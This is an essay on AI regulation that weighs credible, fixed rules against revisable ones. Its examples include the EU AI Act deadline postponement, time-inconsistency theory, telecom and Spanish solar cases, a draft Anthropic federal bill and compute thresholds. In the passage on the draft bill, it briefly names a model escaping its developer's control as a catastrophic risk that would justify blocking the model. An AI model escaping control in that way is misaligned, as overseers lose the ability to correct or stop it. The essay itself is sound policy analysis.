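# Flexible AI rules and credible commitments

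## What makes a commitment credible, and what makes a rule flexible

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence have to decide how easy their rules should be to change. AI develops faster than legislation. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, discusses this as the pacing problem and gives the European Union as an example. EU officials had worked on AI for years, but the spread of generative AI in late 2022 still caught most of them unprepared. Many lawmakers therefore write flexible rules by handing the details to an agency, putting an end date on a law, or leaving regulators room for judgement. But other people plan around rules. A company may have to spend heavily on safety to comply with a rule, and a state may hold back its own AI programme because a rival has promised to do the same. Both have less reason to do so if they suspect that the rule will change.

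### A deadline that moved

The EU's AI Act shows how the problem affects a single company. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for "high-risk" systems, which include running a risk management system and a quality management system, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. A company selling biometric software, one of the high-risk categories, would have had to choose in 2024 between building the safeguards at a normal pace and waiting to see whether the deadline would hold.

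Suppose the work costs €10 million at a normal pace and €16 million in a last-minute rush. (These figures are invented, and they leave out whatever the company gains from a safer product.) If the deadline is certain to hold, building early saves €6 million. If the company thinks the deadline will hold with probability *p*, waiting costs it €16*p* million on average, because it pays nothing if the rule is dropped. Waiting is therefore cheaper whenever *p* is below 10/16, or 62.5 per cent, so the company may do nothing even if it thinks the rule is more likely than not to survive.

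The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the deadline to 2 December 2027 for biometric software and the other uses on the Act's list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. Going by the dates in A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Lawmakers said that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and that keeping the date could not justify the extra cost of complying without them. Companies could have anticipated some of this delay, because the European standards bodies had missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

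A biometrics company that had waited to prepare for the duties gained sixteen months, while one that had prepared on time had already paid for work its rivals could still put off. The amendment also clarified a grace period. If a company puts the first unit of a system on the market before the duties begin, it can keep selling that system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A later start therefore gives companies more time to release systems that qualify for the grace period.

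### Commitment, credibility and predictability

A commitment is a promise about future conduct that can't be broken without some loss or effort. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call a commitment credible when others believe that its maker will follow through. That belief is reasonable if the maker can't break the promise, or would lose more than it gained by doing so. The AI Act's deadline was a commitment in this sense, because the EU could break it only by passing a new law through the Parliament and the Council (the body of member-state governments). By the summer of 2026 lawmakers had decided that breaking the deadline was worth that effort.

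Predictability, which is distinct from credibility, is how well an affected party can foresee which rule will apply to it and how officials will apply it. A regulator that postpones every deadline as soon as companies complain is highly predictable, but its deadlines don't commit it to anything. Conversely, a government may have staked so much on punishing "unreasonable" risks that nobody doubts it will, even though developers have little idea what a court will find unreasonable.

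Severity is also a separate property, since a heavy fine for crossing a precise line is both harsh and easy to foresee. In the calculation above, a fine that raised the cost of being late from €16 million to €25 million would make early building worthwhile if the rule had more than a 40 per cent chance of surviving. A harsh penalty can thus make up for some doubt about whether a rule will survive, as long as its harshness does not lead lawmakers to drop the rule.

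The EU's institutions disagreed over how to make the new start date predictable. The European Commission originally proposed that the duties start within six or twelve months of a Commission decision confirming that the standards were ready, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Parliament and the Council rejected this and set fixed dates. Ireland had called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty, in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company can plan around a fixed date more easily than around a condition, provided it believes the date. There is some room for doubt, because the delay in the standards that led to the first postponement has continued. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament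 timeline.

More credibility is not always better. Hammond and colleagues describe the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which was designed to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership were incapacitated. The threat was believable because there would be little chance to call the launch off, which would also have made a false alarm dangerous. A safety rule that nobody can amend has a mild form of this defect, because it remains just as binding if the people who wrote it misjudged the risk.

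### Who has to believe whom

Credibility is always credibility to someone, and in AI policy it matters in three relations.

A government needs companies to believe that its rules will arrive, last, and apply to their competitors too. It can disappoint them by dropping a rule after a company has paid to comply, as in the biometrics case, or by tightening the rule after the company has built to the earlier version. Companies have some protection, since a government usually has to follow a legal procedure to change a rule and courts can enforce that procedure.

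A company needs both the public and its competitors to believe its safety promises, such as those in a safety framework, a document in which a developer says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. A developer that delays a release to run more tests falls behind if its competitors don't do the same, so each will look for signs that the others mean what they have published. Where no law enforces a promise, the main consequence for a company that breaks it is damage to its reputation.

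States need assurance from one another, but no court above them can reliably force compliance. Hammond and colleagues cite a hypothesis that before the First World War, Germany feared Russia's growing power and Russia had no way to bind itself not to expand, which left Germany with fewer alternatives to war. An agreement to limit AI development would raise a similar difficulty. A state that promises to restrain its own companies also has to convince its rival that the domestic law behind the promise will hold.

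### Three ways to make a rule flexible

In *delegated rulemaking*, a legislature gives an agency or commission the power to write or amend binding rules. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act is an example. The Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). This is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The Commission can amend the number, subject to a veto by the Parliament or the Council, in a process that takes months. It can do so only on technical grounds. For example, more efficient algorithms or hardware may mean that the old figure no longer reflects the state of the art.

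A *sunset clause* ends a law or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. For example, a duty to report large training runs might lapse in 2030 unless parliament voted to keep it. The legislature can let the law end by doing nothing, and it needs no grounds. Everyone knows the date years ahead, but not how the vote will go. Other provisions with end dates continue by default. Under *Article 97* of the EU's AI Act, most of the European Commission's powers to amend the Act run for five years from 1 August 2024, then renew for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end.

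*Discretion* is an official's freedom to choose among several lawful decisions in a particular case. The same article on systemic risk lets the Commission place a single model in the systemic-risk class, with or without a warning from the Act's scientific panel, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of other models in the class under criteria listed in an annex. Such a decision changes only one developer's position and leaves the text of the law as it was. Article 51 sets no waiting period for these decisions, and the Parliament and the Council cannot veto them as they can amendments to the threshold.

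The 2026 postponement used none of these devices. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council decided on 29 June, and the AI Act was amended by ordinary legislation. The EU changed central dates in the Act less than two years after it entered into force, although Schiff had expected updates to major regulations to become harder once it was in place. Putting a rule in a statute makes it slower to change, which has some value for those who rely on the rule, but a legislature with a majority can still change it.

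### Rules and standards

Some laws adapt without amendment because of their wording. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses in economic terms how rules differ from standards. A rule's content is fixed before anyone acts, whereas a court or regulator gives a standard its content afterwards, when judging what somebody did. The figure of 10^25 operations is a rule, and a developer can calculate a model's total before training begins. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent, and part of that ban is a standard. Where such output is foreseeable, the provider must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and what counts as adequate depends on the state of the art.

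Kaplow's argument depends on who bears the cost of working out what the law requires. Rules usually cost more to create because the lawmaker has to settle their content in advance. Standards usually cost more to follow and apply because each person has to interpret them before acting and an adjudicator has to interpret them again later. People are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out at little cost how it applies to their plans. But rules fit their purpose less well. A compute threshold may catch a large model that is harmless and miss a dangerous one whose developer trained it efficiently. A standard fits better and keeps up with the technology, but a company may be unable to say what it requires this year, even if the text has not changed in a decade.

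The word "standard" is confusing here because it has a second meaning. The harmonised standards that arrived late in Europe are detailed technical specifications, and a company whose system conforms to them is presumed to comply with the law. In Kaplow's terms, they are rules. Without them, companies approaching August 2026 faced general duties that nobody had yet defined in detail.

### How officials make an agency rule and a delegated act

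In the United States, Congress often gives an agency the power to write regulations with the force of law. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* describes the default steps, which are the same for creating, amending or repealing a rule. The agency publishes a proposal with its legal basis and typically gives the public at least 30 days to comment. After reviewing the comments, it publishes the final rule with its reasons and responses, and the rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. A White House office reviews significant rules, both as proposals and in final form, for their costs and benefits and for consistency with the president's policy. A court can strike down a rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its powers, breached a constitutional right or skipped a required step, and Congress can overturn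 a rule by a fast-track resolution. However, agencies can issue guidance without a proposal or comment period, and can go straight to a final rule when the full process would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest.

The European counterpart is the delegated act, by which the Commission amends or supplements an EU law under a power in that law. According to EUR-Lex's *Delegated acts*, the law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, and the Commission may change only non-essential elements, through rules that apply to everyone. The Commission consults experts from the member states, and the public normally has four weeks to respond to a draft, according to the European Commission's *Implementing acts*. The Parliament and the Council then generally have two months to object. Under the AI Act they have three months, which either can extend by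 three more, and an objection from either stops the delegated act. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, though acts already in force remain valid. The law can also grant a narrow power, such as the one the Omnibus added, which lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties for a product only where other EU product law gives equivalent protection.

### Three positions

One position is that legislatures should write costly safety duties into law and make them hard to change, because a government that can revise its promises will be tempted to do so once others have acted on them (economists call this time inconsistency). A second is that officials should be able to revise the rules as they learn, because a rule that no longer fits the technology protects nobody and will not last. A third is that the law should set out in advance who may adjust a rule, on what grounds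 and within what limits. This is called bounded discretion.

The three part on five questions of fact:

- Do agencies with discretion really change course in ways that companies cannot foresee? If they rarely do, the case for fixing the rules loses much of its force.
- Do expiry dates and postponements lead people to discount the next deadline, or do they treat each one as a separate event?
- Does discretion lead to regulatory capture, in which the industry steers regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's? Fixed rules may be no safer, if the industry can lobby the legislature instead.
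- Do companies keep safety pledges that they are free to rewrite?
- Can rival states rely on each other's rules when either government could change its own at home?

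## The case for fixing the rules in advance

The main argument for making costly duties hard to change comes from economics. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, imagined a government that wants the best for society and knows what its policies will do. They showed that such a government can still get worse results by choosing the best policy at each moment than by following a rule it cannot revisit. The background paper for their Nobel Prize (2004) names tax rates and monetary policy as areas where this happens.

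### Houses on a flood plain

One of their examples is a flood plain. The following numbers are invented. A house there is worth 10 more to its owner than a house elsewhere, floods would do 30 of damage to it, and levees that prevent the damage cost taxpayers 20 per house. Society does best if nobody builds a house there, because both the levees and the flood damage cost more than the owner gains. The government therefore announces that it will not build levees. If people believe this, nobody builds a house there, because an owner would gain 10 and lose 30.

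Now suppose some people build anyway. The government has to choose between spending 20 per house on levees and letting floods do 30 of damage to each, so it builds the levees. Buyers foresee this and build because they expect protection. Each house leaves its owner 10 better off and taxpayers 20 worse off. The announced policy was time-inconsistent because it stopped being the best choice once the houses were built. Kydland and Prescott note that a law against building on the plain would prevent this.

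Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, but a government that always allowed this would get fewer inventions. The law sets the length of a patent in advance. People argue about how long that should be, but few would seriously propose waiting until each invention exists to decide whether to protect it.

The paper puts the point in general form with two periods. Social welfare *S* depends on policy in each period (π₁ and π₂) and on what people do in each period (*x*₁ and *x*₂). People act in the first period with an eye to the second, so *x*₁ depends partly on π₂. An official who chooses π₂ when the second period arrives takes *x*₁ as given, because it has already happened. The best plan would also count this term, which the official leaves out:

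(∂*x*₁/∂π₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)]

The part before the bracket is the effect of expected later policy on earlier behaviour, such as how many more houses people build because they expect levees. The bracket measures how much that behaviour matters to society, both directly and through its effect on what people do later. If either part is zero, the official's choice is also the best plan, and discretion does no harm. The argument is therefore strongest for rules that require expensive preparation. A regulator loses little by changing the form on which companies report incidents, because few companies invest years ahead to prepare for a form.

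Kydland and Prescott's best-known application is to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government free to set policy each year will be tempted to push inflation above what people expect. People learn to expect this, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment.

They also simulated a government that repeatedly estimates how firms respond to an investment tax credit and adjusts the credit accordingly. In one run, the first two adjustments helped, but performance then deteriorated, and the policy settled at a result clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. In another run, the swings grew with each round. Most runs did settle, but always on a policy that a simple fixed formula could beat. The simulations used assumed values, so they don't measure how often this happens in practice.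 But any regulator that revises its rules from experience faces the same hazard, because firms' past behaviour reflected the rules they expected then, and they will behave differently once they expect revisions.

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate rules that take effect only after two years. With such a delay, the EU could not have used its July 2026 Omnibus to move a deadline that was six days away. For the delay to bind, the legislature must also be unable to repeal it, which is harder to arrange.

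The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, an explanation for general readers, points out that a fixed rule can set different responses for different conditions, provided it does so beforehand. A flood law, for example, could promise levees only to houses that stood before a certain date. The argument depends on the government giving up the freedom to decide after people have acted.

### After the money is spent

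The government on the flood plain doesn't want to exploit anyone, but the temptation to change the terms is greater when doing so lets a government take something from a firm that can no longer walk away. In what economists call the hold-up problem, once one party has made an investment it can't recover, the other has a reason to offer worse terms.

Kydland and Prescott described a case from the energy debates of the 1970s. Some people wanted to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies, and argued correctly that the tax could not affect investments already made. But companies deciding whether to develop the next source of oil would expect the same treatment. Kydland and Prescott suspected that firms were already holding back because they expected price controls.

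An AI developer faces the same risk once it has built a secure facility and hired a testing team to meet a safety rule. The government might add further duties, knowing that the developer will pay for them rather than abandon the facility, or it might relax the rule for latecomers in order to attract their business.

In another invented example, safeguards cost a firm 100 today. If the rule survives, they are worth 150 to the firm, because customers and regulators require them and competitors must buy them too. If the rule is dropped, they are worth nothing. If the probability that the rule survives is *p*, the safeguards have an expected value of 150*p*, so the firm invests only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

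Officials review the rule periodically, and it has an 85 per cent chance of surviving each review, independently of the others. With two reviews, the rule has a 72 per cent chance of surviving both, so the investment has an expected value of about 108 and the firm goes ahead. With three, the chance falls to 61 per cent and the expected value to 92, so the firm does not invest. A government could therefore conduct every review in good faith and keep the rule most of the time, yet nobody would have built the safeguards. The firm would invest with three reviews ahead only if the rule had at least an 87.4 per cent chance of surviving each one.

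This result depends on the assumptions. If the firm receives its 150 in three instalments of 50, one after each review that the rule survives, the expected value rises to about 109 and the firm invests. The safeguards may also be worth something without the rule, since security measures built to comply with it also protect against actual theft. If they kept a value of 30, the firm would need only a 58 per cent chance that the rule survives. Frequent reviews therefore discourage investment most when it pays off late and has no other use.

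### Telephone networks in five countries

Telecommunications offers a test, because a company that has laid cables cannot move them elsewhere. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compares case studies of telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. It examines how political institutions, regulatory procedures and economic conditions affected the risk of "administrative expropriation", in which officials take an investment's value through regulation without seizing the company.

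Levy and Spiller found that performance could be satisfactory under a wide range of regulatory procedures, as long as something restrained arbitrary action by officials. Without a commitment to such restraint, long-term private investment would not take place. Some countries might need inflexible rules to make that commitment, and in some, public ownership might be the only workable arrangement. They also found that a country could build regulatory credibility in unpromising conditions.

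A later paper, *The Institutions of Regulation*, separates the incentives in a regulatory system, such as its pricing formula, from its governance, which limits officials' discretion and provides ways to settle disputes about those limits. It credits Levy and Spiller with the insight that incentives make a real difference only once governance is in place. A pricing formula that would give a telephone company a generous return is little reason to invest if a minister can override it before an election.

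The United Kingdom complicates the case for fixing the rules themselves. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994) report in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* that investment jumped even though the country had little experience of regulating private utilities and no constitutional protection against government discretion. Regulators even tightened the caps on British Telecom's prices, which Spiller and Vogelsang interpret largely as a response to growing competition and better cost and demand conditions. They trace the government's commitment to the courts' tradition of upholding contracts, backed by several weaker supports that reinforced one another. Investors apparently accepted changing terms when they trusted the institutions that would limit the changes. *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in telecommunications*, a World Bank comparison of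 five country studies, likewise concludes that some countries can give a regulator substantial discretion because of the institutions they already have.

Politicians can limit their own future choices by handing a decision to an agency. Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, studied why independent regulators, rare in Europe in the early 1980s, had spread so widely by the end of the century. One reason was that governments opening utilities to private investors wanted to make their commitments more credible. Investors feared what elected politicians might do, and a regulator independent of those politicians gave them some reassurance.

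Five case studies can show how a mechanism works, but not how large its effect is. The comparison with AI is also loose. A telephone company serves one territory with equipment it cannot move, whereas an AI developer can sell the same model in many countries and use its chips for other work. That gives the developer more protection against hold-up by any single government. But money spent on meeting one country's particular safety rule is more like the telephone company's equipment, because it is hard to put to use elsewhere.

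### Spain's solar payments

Spain shows what can happen when a government makes a generous promise and later finds it can't afford to keep it. Royal Decree 661/2007 guaranteed solar plants a fixed price for their electricity for 25 years and a lower price afterwards, and said that later tariff revisions would not apply to plants already in operation. The decree aimed for 371 megawatts of photovoltaic capacity, but developers connected more than 2,000 megawatts in 2008 alone. Spain was also holding consumers' electricity prices below the cost of the system, and by 2013 the accumulated shortfall had passed €25 billion.

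The government cut the payments to existing plants in stages. In 2010 it capped the hours for which photovoltaic plants could collect the tariff, and in 2012 it put a 7 per cent tax on revenue from electricity generation. In 2013 it abolished the scheme. The replacement gave existing plants a return of about 7.4 per cent before tax over their whole regulatory lives, and what they had already earned counted toward that return. The owners had little choice but to keep running the plants, because they had already paid for the panels and sunlight cost nothing.

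Foreign investors responded with about fifty arbitration claims, most of them under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects cross-border investment in energy. In *Charanne v. Spain* (2016) the tribunal rejected a claim over the 2010 cuts. In *Eiser v. Spain* (2017) the tribunal awarded €128 million over the later changes, but a review committee annulled the award in 2020 because one arbitrator had not disclosed ties to the claimants' damages experts. The American company NextEra won €290.6 million in 2019. Spain has resisted paying, with support from the European Commission, which treats payments to investors from inside the EU as unlawful state aid.

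Construction of new solar plants almost stopped for several years after 2013, but this can't be attributed to lost trust alone, because Spain had already suspended subsidies for new plants in January 2012. The arbitration shows how weak a remedy compensation can be when it arrives years later, if at all. Spanish investors could not use the treaty against their own government. An American AI company in a dispute with the US government would have no such treaty either, so it would have to rely on domestic courts and on how the law was written.

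### Anthropic's draft bill

A draft federal bill from the AI developer Anthropic applies much of this thinking to frontier AI. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, and the company confirmed that it was circulating a draft, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026). *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page text with some of the penalties left blank. The bill would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's frontier AI law. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days, and pay outside evaluators to assess their models every 180 days.

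The draft sets narrow conditions for blocking a model, which Stanciuc (2026) lists in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash*. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and it must involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Rijo adds that a single court in Washington would hear the petitions and that a first suspension would last 45 days.

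These terms would let a developer know years ahead who could halt its model and on what grounds. Anthropic had reason to want that, because in June the Commerce Department had restricted access to two of its models without published criteria or notice, as the think tank R Street recounts.

Critics say the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, who could certify themselves. The court would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. State legislatures and state courts would lose the power to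 suspend a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks a court order would probably be harder to get than it is now. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and disputes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard. The company wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical hazards, and it accepts that the bar can't be too high for the power ever to be used. Cimino said the damage thresholds came directly from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. Anthropic would also rewrite the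 passage on state laws to make clearer that states could still regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model.

Mowshowitz rejects the comparison with workplace safety, where mistakes are usually limited in scale. He argues that a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to block a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. How far apart the two sides are depends partly on whether the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place, as Cimino's statement says. The Commerce Department used export controls in June. If Cimino's reading is right, the government would keep a fast way to stop a model, which weakens the critics' charge, but developers would have little protection against another order like June's.

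Kydland and Prescott's reasoning also supports the critics on one point. Once millions of people and businesses depend on a model, blocking it harms them, and a court that must count this harm will be more reluctant to act. The model's users are in the same position as homeowners on the flood plain. A developer that foresees the court's reluctance has a reason to release early and widely. The draft's conditions for blocking mostly make it safer to invest in models, while its duties on testing and security would reward investment in safeguards. The hold-up argument is a reason to protect those duties from revision.

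Quartz (2026) reported that in June Anthropic had called for binding regulation and said that state rules should stand unless Congress passed rules at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal. Anthropic has kept pressing for federal rules since the leak. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported on 1 December that Anthropic's chief executive had again asked the government to apply the company's proposals to all frontier developers, and that the proposals had been poorly received outside the company.

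### Whether anyone can write the right rule now

The case for fixing the rules depends on lawmakers being able to write a good rule today. Kydland and Prescott gave their imaginary government a clear goal and full knowledge of what its policies would do, to show that discretion fails even then. They admitted that economists did not understand the business cycle that well. Until economists did, Kydland and Prescott recommended steady policies such as constant tax rates and constant growth in the money supply. AI policy has no obvious equivalent, because a duty that stays the same while models become more capable may protect the public less each year.

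Spain's tariff had this defect. The decree fixed a price for 25 years just before the cost of solar panels fell steeply, and that price attracted several times the capacity the government had planned to pay for. The government hurt investors by breaking its promise, but keeping it would have meant overpaying for decades. People have more reason to doubt that a fixed rule will last as it becomes more burdensome to keep.

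Compute thresholds are also likely to fit less well as the technology changes, as LawAI, a legal research group, warned in comments on a draft report for California. LawAI expects legislators to leave out ways of updating the rule unless someone champions them, and notes that the final version of SB 1047, an earlier Californian safety bill, included almost no such provisions.

An imperfect fixed rule can be better than a well-designed one that nobody prepares for. In the example with three reviews, the firm builds no safeguards, whereas a permanent rule would get them built, and some might address the right danger. This argument gets weaker the faster the technology moves. Anthropic's draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, and many state laws would be overridden, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim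 finds this indefensible in a bill from a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI systems might be fully capable of improving themselves as early as 2027.

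## The case for keeping the rules revisable

Supporters of revisable rules think a fixed AI rule will stop fitting the technology within a few years, and that people will then stop relying on it. A company has little reason to invest based on a rule that it expects parliament to repeal or officials to stop enforcing. Spain promised its solar plants stable payments for 25 years and began cutting them after three. Making a rule hard to amend therefore makes it more credible only while the rule still makes sense.

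### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Legislators use training compute as a threshold because a developer can calculate it before training begins, but they are worried about what the model will be able to do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between the qualities that deserve extra scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

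The compromise gets worse as algorithms and training data improve, because developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and training becomes three times as efficient each year. After three years it is 27 times as efficient, so about 3.7 × 10^24 operations achieve what took 10^26 when the law passed. A developer could match the models that worried the legislature while staying far below the threshold.

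The estimate of about threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is a little lower, at about 2.5 times a year, within a range of 1.5 to 7.5. It combines four earlier estimates, but the main one, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns the cost of running finished models, whereas a compute threshold counts only the compute used in training.

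Recent guesses for training itself are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to 50-fold. Ho calls the evidence shoddy, partly because developers often keep their training compute secret. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, for which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute.

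| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations that match 10^26 after three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tadepalli, low end | 1.5 times | about 3 × 10^25 |
| Tadepalli, combined | 2.5 times | about 6 × 10^24 |
| Example above | 3 times | about 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Tadepalli, high end | 7.5 times | about 2 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10 times | 10^23 |
| MIRI | 60 times | about 5 × 10^20 |

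Even by the lowest estimate, the threshold is more than three times too high after three years. A legislature could write a yearly reduction into the law, but it would have to pick a rate. If it lowered the threshold threefold each year and the true rate was tenfold, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years.

Efficiency also differs between developers at any one time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers' own techniques can change the compute required for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that some methods improve a finished model by letting it use more compute when it answers. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count this additional compute.

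Some people want the threshold to rise instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold of 10^26 that would rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued for three years, a threshold that followed the frontier would have to rise 125-fold. Over the same period, one that tracked a constant level of capability would have to fall 27-fold at the threefold rate. The first threshold would then be about 3,400 times the second, and a fixed threshold would serve neither purpose. Officials who revise a threshold therefore have to decide what it is for, and until they do, developers can't tell whether it will rise or fall.

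Lowering the compute threshold also works only for a while. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics chip were enough, governments could no longer rely on controlling compute.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Option value is what a decision-maker gains by being able to choose later, with better information. It can be large when the technology is uncertain, but the government also has to count the investment it loses while companies wait for its decision.

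Suppose a government can lock in a safety rule for five years or leave it open to amendment. In this invented example, the locked rule has a 40 per cent chance of turning out to be misplaced, perhaps because it covers the wrong models. A misplaced rule does 50 units of harm, through the dangers it misses and the money it wastes, so locking the rule in has an expected harm of 20. If the government leaves the rule open, it can correct the mistake, but companies put off some safeguards because they don't trust the rule to last, which does the public 12 units of harm. On these figures, the government should keep the rule open because the expected harm is lower.

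In general, revisability wins when

*q* × *H* > *L*

where *q* is the chance that a fixed rule is misplaced, *H* is the harm it then does, and *L* is the value of the investment lost through uncertainty. With these figures, the government should lock the rule in only if *q* is below 24 per cent.

The loss *L* should include only investment that a fixed rule would have secured. If companies expect parliament to repeal a bad rule, they will invest less under a fixed rule too. Suppose these doubts would have caused the public a loss of 5 even under a fixed rule. Revisability then accounts for only 7 of the 12, and it is the better choice whenever the chance of a misplaced rule is above 14 per cent. The more likely a fixed rule is to be repealed, the less a government loses by making it revisable from the start.

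The calculation also assumes that officials will correct a misplaced rule. If they corrected it only 60 per cent of the time, revising would save an expected 12 instead of 20, which only just covers the original loss. An amending power that nobody uses is worse than a fixed rule, because it exposes companies to uncertainty without giving the public a corrected rule.

### Radical Optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) make the fullest argument for preparing to revise the rules. Both work at LawAI, the legal research group that warned California about outdated thresholds. They want governments to avoid overregulating now while building the capacity to regulate well later. They assume that AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody can yet say what the main risks will be. They also assume that some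 government oversight is inevitable for a technology with military uses, and that suitable institutions take years to build.

Much of what Winter and Bullock propose is about information. Developers would report test results and security measures to government, auditors would check the companies' claims, and the law would protect employees who disclose serious dangers. Governments would hire experts before they needed them and test models themselves. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on this, because even a small chance of improving such a large transition would justify the cost. They are much more cautious about imposing costs on companies.

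They would also let agencies define which models a law covers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for R1's base model. California would have needed a new statute to change the cost threshold, whereas an agency could have changed its own definition much faster. But Winter and Bullock acknowledge that earlier versions of the bill had a definition that was easier to update. Legislators probably added the cost threshold to assure start-ups that the law would affect only very large businesses, and an agency with the power to change the threshold could have broken that commitment.

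*Radical Optionality* avoids much of the hold-up problem because it requires little of companies at first. Winter and Bullock estimate that one reporting rule, proposed under President Biden, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A new administration can therefore cancel the preparations as well as the rules, and a later government may then lack information it wants.

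The strategy works less well for safeguards that companies need years to build. Winter and Bullock argue that governments can't wait for clear evidence of danger, because institutions have long lead times. A developer that must redesign its data centres to keep spies out has a long lead time too. If the government says only that it may regulate security later, the developer has little reason to start now. Winter and Bullock propose publishing detailed voluntary standards and making them a condition of federal grants and contracts. That would reward early work, at least for companies that want government money.

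### Acting before the evidence is complete

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue for acting early and revising the rules afterwards. They treat AI as a complex system, one whose many parts interact so that small changes can have large and unexpected effects. For instance, a defect in one widely used model can spread to every product built on it.

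Forecasts are unreliable in such systems. Kolt and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to resist AI for at least several years. Earlier models had solved 2 per cent of the problems, but OpenAI's o3 solved over 25 per cent. A legislature that had based detailed rules on the earlier result would have needed new ones almost immediately.

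From this they argue that regulators may do better with open-ended standards than with detailed rules that try to anticipate every case. They also think frameworks such as the EU's AI Act can benefit from not specifying what information would lead officials to change them, because nobody can list the relevant surprises beforehand. A company will see this differently, because it has to pay for advice on what the standard means now, as Kaplow's analysis of rules and standards implies, and also has to guess what evidence would lead officials to change it.

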